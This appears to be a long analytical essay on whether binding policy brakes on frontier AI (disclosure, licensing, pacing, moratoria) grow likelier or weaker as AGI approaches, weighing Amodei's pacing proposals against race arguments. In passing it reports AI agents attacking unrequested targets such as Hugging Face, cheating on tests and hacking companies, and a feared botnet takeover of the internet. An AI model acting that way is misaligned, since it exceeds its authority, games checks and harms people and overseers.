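# Whether Policy Brakes on AI Become Likelier or Weaker as AGI Approaches

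## What a policy brake is and what the two sides dispute

A policy brake is any government measure that slows, limits or stops the development or release of the most capable AI systems. For example, a government can require companies to report on their safety work, delay a product's release until it passes a test, cap the computing power that goes into a new system, or ban a line of research. A binding brake has legal force, unlike a company's voluntary pledge.

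People who study AI disagree about what will happen to these brakes as the technology nears human ability. Some expect them to become most likely just before that point, when danger, accidents and lost jobs are plain to see. Others argue that brakes will be least likely then, because governments will treat AI as a national-security race and investors will have put too much money into it for anyone to stop. A third view is that the outcome depends on how long the final stage of development takes compared with how long a legislature needs to act.

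That stretch ends at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI, reserves the term for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) counts only AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. The choice of definition matters for politics because, under the second, expensive human-level machines could exist for years before AGI, giving governments something visible to react to. Under Aguirre's definition, AGI could exist first inside a single company's data centre. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI greatly exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. Frontier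 AI means the most capable models at a given time.

### Brakes ranked by strength

The mildest measure, which barely counts as a brake, is a duty to disclose. California's SB 53 makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, with penalties capped at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law sets no level of safety a company must reach. A developer, it adds, could publish a statement that it does essentially nothing about these risks, and could drop any commitment by posting a new policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster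 than detailed rules can follow.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires leading AI companies to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. Dunne (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires this by law. However, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditors check each company against its own published standards, so a company that commits to little can pass easily.

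Some policy brakes let the government block a model's release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect put into law what the Trump administration already does, so a government can hold back a model before Congress has passed any licensing statute. A narrower bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

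Limits on training, or on recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing much of the work of building their more capable successors), apply before there is a product to release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let a federal AI office set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The goal of such rules is pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among those who want pacing.

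Pacing rules differ considerably in what an inspector would have to check. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares six of them, several from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One reserves minimum shares of a company's compute (its chips and the power to run them) for customers and for safety research, so an inspector would need to know how the company classifies its computing. Another requires researchers to use a model that is some months old (nine in the group's example). A third caps the risk of catastrophe at, say, 1 percent a month, and enforcing it would require measuring that risk, which nobody yet knows how to do.

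The strongest brake is a moratorium. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, has published the fullest design for a worldwide ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so companies have already exceeded the proposed limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that states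 could carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that develop superintelligence where other methods fail.

### Demand, adoption and effect

Polls showing that voters want slower AI, a signed state law, and an actual slowdown in AI progress are different things. Writers on both sides infer each from the one before, but each inference needs its own evidence.

Demand for limits on AI often fails to become law. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Scher and colleagues cite the statement with approval but concede that the political will for their proposed treaty does not yet exist. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped from the state's RAISE Act after months of negotiation under heavy industry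 influence. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation. Its successor, SB 53, caps fines at $1 million.

A policy brake may not slow AI progress much even if it is adopted. Suppose every lab obeys a law that pauses capability research for twelve months. Compute keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's scenario it doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late needs only one eighth of its compute, instead of one half, to follow its planned research path. If it still uses half, it moves faster than planned and recovers part of the lost time.

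How much lost time a lab makes up after a pause depends on assumptions from a companion paper, Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Research capacity grows with the square root of compute and doubles every year, so a lab's research effort between month *a* and month *b* is proportional to 2^(*b*/12) − 2^(*a*/12). (Better models also speed up research, but that speedup depends only on how far the lab has got, so it cancels out of the comparison.) At full speed, going from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at everything takes 18 months, or 2^1.5 − 1 ≈ 1.83 units of effort. A lab that pauses for the first twelve months starts from 2^1 = 2 and finishes when 2^(*T*/12) reaches 3.83, in month 23. The twelve-month pause therefore delays the end by about five months. If the same pause began in month 15, it would delay the end by ten or eleven months, because the lab would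 have so little work left during which to catch up.

A pause in one country also leaves rivals elsewhere free to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind takes twelve months to catch up, because it draws 81 percent of its early progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes.

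A pause by both countries can also become harder to sustain over time. The supply of chips keeps growing while model development is paused, so each month a country that cheats could reach the frontier faster, and the other side would need tighter and more expensive monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 at month 24, and cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. Gan took several key inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments and assumed others, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact timing.

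A law can also take time to apply after it passes. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, AI would also take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to overtaking the top experts. If Congress passed the act on the day coding became fully automated, most of it would take effect at about that point.

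### The question in dispute

The two sides disagree about whether the adoption of a binding brake becomes more or less likely as AI becomes more capable. The dispute is about a hazard rate, which here means the chance that a brake is adopted in a given period if none has been adopted before. The case for timing rests on a further calculation that combines this rate with the length of the final stretch.

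Whether brakes become likelier or weaker can depend on the kind of brake. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a federal government that has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but also an emerging consensus across state bills on published safety frameworks. Restraint is growing if measured by disclosure laws, but absent if measured by moratoria, so a forecast that does not name its brake is hard to score. The interesting cases are brakes that can hold a model back, which requires the power to block a release or something stronger.

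Forecasters have often left this question out. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) derives its dates from compute, labour and how far AI automates its own research. One of its developers then moved their own median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors in the model and shortages of data. Such dates are useful for picturing what happens if governments don't intervene, but they are a poor guide if governments become more or less likely to intervene at the very capability levels the model covers.

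Adding regulation to a forecast as a random accident does not fix this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use this method for economic depressions. Suppose a depression comes every 200 years, which makes the chance of one about 10 percent per 20 years, and half of them would delay AGI past 2043. The risk of such a delay is then 5 percent. The method is reasonable for depressions because their frequency has little to do with AI capabilities. A forecaster who used it for regulation would look up how often governments have halted a technology and apply that same rate to a year of limited chatbots and to a year in which machines take over most office work. A constant rate assumes that both sides are wrong, since each expects the risk of regulatory delay to change as AGI approaches.

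Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this mistake. Given AGI, they expect the odds of regulation "to rise massively", because people will fear for their jobs and governments will see the security implications. They put the chance that regulation derails AGI before 2043 at 30 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* likewise attributes to regulation much of the chance that AGI takes more than three years to come into wide use. But even if regulation depends on capability, more capable AI could make it either more or less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list national security among the reasons for governments to intervene, while the opposing camp sees it as a reason for them to hurry.

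### The dispute since 2009

The dispute dates back to at least 2009, when *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009, though later writers usually credit it to Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong together) described two camps. Some writers wanted regulation to slow progress toward human-level AI, and others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, the paper itself suggested that AGI would be so destabilizing that world leaders might cooperate more than usual.

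Shulman and Armstrong (2011) later gave reasons why AI could be both more important and harder to control than nuclear weapons. States have more to gain from controlling AI because nuclear deterrence is fairly stable, which makes one more nuclear power tolerable, while AI that designs its own successors endangers every state, through an accident or through the dominance of whichever country gets there first. But the prospect of dominance also makes cheating on a treaty attractive. If research accelerates enough, a rival a few months behind could be many technological generations behind in weapons, and a cheat who wins need not fear later sanctions. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would find it harder to coordinate on AI than on nuclear arms, and that an outright ban would seem to need strong evidence of very high near-term risk.

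Others were more pessimistic. Mark Gubrud argued in 1997 that molecular nanotechnology, which AGI might help develop, would make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder. John McGinnis wrote in 2010 that governments should fund safe AI instead of regulating it, partly because people could do AGI research in a garage, where no inspector would find it. Hiding the research this way is much less plausible now, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical for this reason. Matthew Scherer had already argued in 2015 that the growing role of large corporations and governments in AI made it easier to regulate. But Scher and colleagues also warn that the advantage may not last, since hardware spreads and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

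Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested in 2012 that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes the prospect of AGI evident to the public and policymakers. They added that full AGI might follow soon afterwards, while a new kind of arms-control treaty would take much longer to negotiate.

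## The case that restraint becomes likelier

People who expect brakes to become more likely note that legislators rarely restrict a technology over harms that are only forecast. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes this problem from a developer's perspective. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected AI to reshape every area of policy within a few years. But judged by what the models could do then, AI looked more like a new consumer app or a cryptocurrency, and few policymakers saw a reason to interfere. Nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them either, so an early law might have created paperwork and missed the real risks.

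On this view both obstacles shrink as AI improves. Stronger models have effects that people outside the field notice, including harms that legislators can cite. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have a grievance and often a union to press it. Some researchers and officials who had resisted restrictions change their minds because of the new evidence. A delay also has a clearer use by then, because researchers can spend it studying dangerous behaviour in existing models. If each step makes the next more likely, the hazard rate of a brake rises as AGI approaches.

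### Visible capabilities and harms

The clearest sign for Amodei was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. The company declined to release it publicly because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Amodei wrote that Mythos proved that AI models are tools of national strategic consequence, and that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable".

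The Trump administration's conduct in the following months is better evidence for this view than anything a company wrote. In public the administration opposed "an FDA for AI", but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted a hands-off approach was untenable. Fears about hacking had already led them to improvise regulation twice that summer. According to Fortune (2026), export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to postpone general access to GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. So a government that disliked regulation in principle held back two companies' models once it thought they were dangerous, though it did so case by case and without a new law from Congress.

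State lawmakers also reacted to visible harm. The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote in September that reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies should serve as a "warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that could persuade people that worse is coming. These legislators already favoured regulation, so their alarm is weaker evidence that minds are changing than the administration's reversal is.

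Job losses could lead people who don't worry about losing control of AI to support a halt, because a halt, as Scher and colleagues note, would also address mass unemployment. But a government can respond to unemployment without slowing AI. Amodei thinks lasting job losses are a real possibility, and the remedies in the June essay are wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if necessary, long-term income support. Job losses therefore make a brake likelier only if displaced workers come to want limits on AI more than compensation.

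### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei moved towards supporting stricter regulation over about eighteen months. In 2025 Anthropic supported disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. He called for regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory third-party testing in four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and a government power to block models that fail. He added that AI might one day be more comparable to weaponizable nuclear material than to aeroplanes, which could call for harsher rules, but that it was too early to write them.

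Three months later Amodei wanted to slow AI development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was small, but the incident alarmed Amodei, who worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

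In the same essay, Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense when an open letter proposed one in 2023, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in relevant ways, so researchers can learn from them, and Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

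This matters for the hazard rate because it removes a respectable reason for opposing a brake. Someone who thinks a delay would be wasted should oppose it however frightened they are. But the argument about 2023 considers only how researchers would have used the time, and legislators could have used it too. Amodei's June essay says that Congress can take several years to act and that early policy measures are at least a year behind the technology. If that is right, a pause in 2023 would have been useful for letting the law catch up.

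The September plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
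3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement. A fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), the fifth would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

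The speed limit is a waiting period. When a company finishes a frontier model that is significantly more capable than the last, it could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could lengthen the wait substantially. Until then, its researchers would have to rely on older models. The rule therefore restricts companies more as development speeds up. With a 60-day wait, researchers would do without the newest model for about a third of the time if a new generation takes six months to build, and until its successor is ready if a generation takes two months.

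Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose model section 1 described. He supports the rule but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China.

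Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. In September he also said that democracies could slow down on their own by no more than their companies' lead over China. His change of mind is therefore good evidence that support for pacing can grow as AI advances, but not that support for a moratorium is growing, at least among the heads of AI companies.

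### Other insiders

Amodei had favoured some regulation since at least 2023, so he was easier to persuade than most executives. But many people across the industry moved toward restraint at about the same time, which makes the case stronger.

In June OpenAI called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

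The letter's signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they want mechanisms ready for later use and do not ask anyone to slow down now. Notebookcheck adds that they have in mind a slowdown that outsiders could verify. The letter shows that many insiders want the option of a brake, but not that they want to use it.

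In early September Pachocki went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By then OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development because of the Hugging Face incident, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). When Amodei's essay appeared that month, the heads of three rival companies endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access, in a reply reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Parekh notes that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells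 the chips, dissented.

All of these companies kept building. They defend this by saying they are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down but each loses by slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that progress may soon have to slow and that no single lab can risk going first. This position is coherent and explains why the companies ask governments for rules. But a company with no intention of slowing down would say the same thing, so their willingness to make sacrifices is better evidence of their intentions than their statements.

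AI companies have so far made real but small sacrifices for safety. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In November it also adopted its own 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends the law require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to the need to balance safety against pressure from investors. Parekh lists further steps, including moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work and pausing the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic has better safeguards against misuse.

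Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the final stretch, and that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) harshly criticizes the plan. Häggström had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, Häggström changed the slower speed from 50 km/h to 85.

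*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to the strategy behind these steps. Anthropic's theory is that a leading company can pull its rivals toward better safety practices, which it calls a race to the top. But the company has to stay near the front to do that, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

### Who gains from the rules

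Critics also doubt the motives of companies that ask for regulation. One concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules, or the people who enforce them, to suit itself. For example, a large AI company might support expensive tests that smaller competitors can't afford. The timing of Anthropic's June warning about self-improving AI also invites suspicion. Scientific American noted that it came days after the company had filed confidentially to go public.

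Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial ambition comes first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the stock-market listing. In Karpf's view, Anthropic wants the government to require everyone else to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf's most specific objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors can rely on the government and the threat of heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily, and who earn a fraction of what its engineers earn, will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

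David Sacks, a former Trump official, made the charge from the other political side. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said refusing would show that the campaign was a bid for regulatory capture. Anthropic's measures in November partly meet that challenge.

The November proposals also don't fully fit the capture theory. They would make the embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which answers part of Karpf's complaint. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

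Even if the critics are right about motives, regulatory capture is a better reason to doubt a brake's quality than its likelihood. A company that expects to profit from a rule will lobby for it, which makes adoption more likely. The danger is that the rule would be weak and legislators would think they had dealt with the problem.

### Disaster and international agreement

The steps so far are gradual, but a catastrophe could bring severe curbs much faster. If a lab's model caused a disaster that killed many people, and investigators could show which company was responsible, politicians would face an angry public and have only a handful of companies to restrict. Berkowitz suggests that AI executives already have something like this in mind, since publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be their only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

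The argument is plausible for the country where the disaster happens, but weaker for the world as a whole. If that country shut down the leading projects, others could still develop AGI abroad or in secret, and it would then arrive later without being any safer. To prevent that, governments would have to suppress dangerous AI research everywhere, at least as forcefully as they now try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

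Scher and colleagues think the will for a halt could develop without a disaster, and they expect countries to sign on once governments understand the risks better. They think the United States and China, which would have to lead, could together bring in nearly every other state. They have already drafted a treaty, with a version that countries can adopt in stages, so that leaders who become alarmed have terms ready to negotiate.

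China has shown little sign of alarm so far. Berkowitz wrote in September that no one there was having the same change of heart as the American executives, though the White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's November essay welcomes. Waiting for leaders to be convinced is also risky. Chips will spread in the meantime, and Scher and colleagues warn that AI may also begin to speed up its own development. Governments could become willing to stop AI only after a halt has become much harder to enforce.

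## The case that restraint becomes weaker

People who expect brakes to weaken agree that stronger AI will alarm governments, but they think leaders who come to believe in the danger will also see a military and economic prize, so each month of delay will seem a greater loss. On this view, the chance that governments adopt a binding brake in a given month, if they have not already done so, falls as AGI approaches, even if public worry grows.

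People who describe these pressures disagree about what governments should do, so a reader can accept their forecast without accepting their policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to win the AI race, although he fears a close one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article by Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, treats the race as a trap that governments should escape.

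### The growing value of a lead

Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, was the first full statement of the race argument. One chapter, *The free world must prevail*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a lead in technology matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

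Aschenbrenner then supposes that superintelligence does the work of billions of scientists and fits a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would equal the technology gap between the coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. A country that paused for six months while its rival continued would lose five years of military progress relative to that rival. If AI improved itself very quickly, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, perhaps even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its nuclear weapons before they were used.

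This is also a reason to doubt that frightened leaders will sign a treaty, a hope Aschenbrenner calls "fanciful". If Washington and Beijing both believe in AGI strongly enough to fear it, they will also believe that a lag of a few months could become permanent. That gives each the motive to cheat that Shulman and Armstrong described in 2011. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so a secret crash programme would not have given either side a decisive advantage. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, since the first country to cheat could threaten all the others. Aschenbrenner expects an AI treaty to be fragile for the same reason.

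He does allow for one kind of restraint. The leading country might have to slow down for perhaps six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe, and it could "cash in" part of its lead to do so. A two-year lead would leave enough time for this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin. The forecast therefore depends on how large the lead is at that point. Scher and colleagues estimate the American lead at around six months, so a pause of that length would use up almost all of it. Amodei's limit on how far democracies can slow down alone follows the same reasoning.

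Critics doubt that a lead is worth so much. Abiri notes that on Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that military dominance might require a very large gap in capability. A rival could prevent such a gap by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres.

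These are good objections to racing, but they don't show that governments will stop. A government whose lead is shrinking has less time to spend on safety and may feel more pressure to hurry. Beliefs about who is ahead can matter more than the actual gap. Abiri warns that even a rumour that a rival is months from AGI could destabilize international relations before anyone has built it.

### Control by security officials

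Aschenbrenner also expects different people to be in charge. In *IV. The Project*, the essay's next chapter, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no startup can handle superintelligence. Officials would make the final decisions in rooms built for classified work. He dismisses proposals to license frontier models, though he calls them well-intentioned.

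As AI goes from being a consumer product to a strategic asset, power over it moves from officials responsible mainly for protecting the public to those responsible for the country's position against its rivals. This could weaken brakes even if nobody intends it, because the new officials will be blamed if China pulls ahead but will get little credit for preventing an accident.

Secrecy weakens restraint further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that racing countries have reason to hide research from competitors, which also hides it from the public and makes democratic debate harder. The debate can also narrow. According to Abiri, treating AI as a security matter turns a choice among several reasonable rules into a yes-or-no question about national survival, which makes lenient regulation look like the only patriotic answer.

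However, security officials can also restrain AI. The export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in the summer of 2026 were a security measure. Political scientists call it securitization when someone successfully presents an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures, which can include a halt, seem justified.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have also held up less well than his forecasts about computing and energy, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks them. The post says that commercial deals and looser export controls depart from the security response he expected. A government that thought every month of its lead was decisive would probably not loosen its export controls. So either American officials do not yet value the lead as highly as Aschenbrenner does, or commercial interests sometimes outweigh it.

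### Money already committed

Commercial interests can also work against brakes. A company that hopes to build AGI has to buy chips, sign power contracts and raise capital long before its models earn anything. If a law delays those models by a year, the revenue comes a year late, while loans come due and the chips age. The sums grow as AGI gets closer. Aschenbrenner expected companies worth $10 trillion and single computing clusters costing a trillion. A pause of a given length would therefore destroy more wealth the later it came.

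A data centre built to train frontier models is worth less if nobody may train them, so opposing a pause to protect its value differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue a bad project only because they have already paid for it. The data centre's owners, their investors and perhaps the region that hosts it would know exactly what they had lost, while people whom a pause saved from a disaster would never know it. Companies and investors therefore have a strong reason to lobby against a brake.

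Money can also affect the debate less directly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out in August 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's thesis. This gave him a financial interest in persuading others, though it doesn't make the thesis wrong.

The claim about regions is the weakest part of this argument. Data centres have met opposition in many of the places that host them. *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Americans in both parties objecting to lost farmland, strained water supplies and higher electricity bills. State legislators who used to offer tax breaks are now introducing restrictions at a record pace, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro ordered developers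 who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and environmental protection. Rules about where companies can build do not limit what they can train, but they show that investment can create opponents of AI as well as supporters.

### What American leaders said in September 2026

Amodei's September 12, 2026 call to slow down was a useful test of these arguments. Because it came from inside the industry, politicians could not easily dismiss it as an outsider's view, but the most powerful Republicans answered by talking about China.

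In Ireland the next day, President Trump said the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins". According to the Associated Press, he also said that winning would help to deal with the risks, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings.

House Speaker Mike Johnson, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote, gave the same reason. On CNN that day, he said "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). He also wanted to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" from Congress (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). Two days later, he said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no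 moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken this position before Amodei's essay appeared. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he said that if China were to pull away, "nothing else would matter". This is an extreme form of race fear, the belief that slowing down would hand a rival a decisive advantage, because it implies that no safety benefit could justify giving up the lead.

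But Bessent's later statements were milder. On September 16 he said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). In October he criticized "alarmism" about AI but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). By November the two governments had set up a dialogue where they could compare methods for testing models and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

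These statements are strong evidence that a moratorium is unlikely in the near future, because they come from people who could block one. They are weaker evidence against milder brakes, since Trump said "we can put guardrails" and Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", though neither gave details. The statements also don't show that resistance is steadily growing, because Bessent became more willing to talk about risk between September and November, while AI kept improving.

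### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri calls the policy behind such statements the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules now in the hope that a lasting lead will let them write the rules later. Companies encourage this. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models.

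Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. A 2023 draft of the rules on generative AI would have required licences across the board. The final version dropped this requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri admits that the evidence for China is more circumstantial, because outsiders cannot see how Beijing makes decisions. International agreements have weakened too. The only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, from the first global summit on AI safety, was to meet again.

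Abiri shows convincingly that politicians and companies use the race as an argument against regulation, but they did so long before AGI seemed close. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument's continued use cannot by itself show that brakes are becoming less likely. Better evidence would be people growing more opposed to brakes as AI improves. But Amodei, who told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would hand its power to adversaries, has since moved towards pacing.

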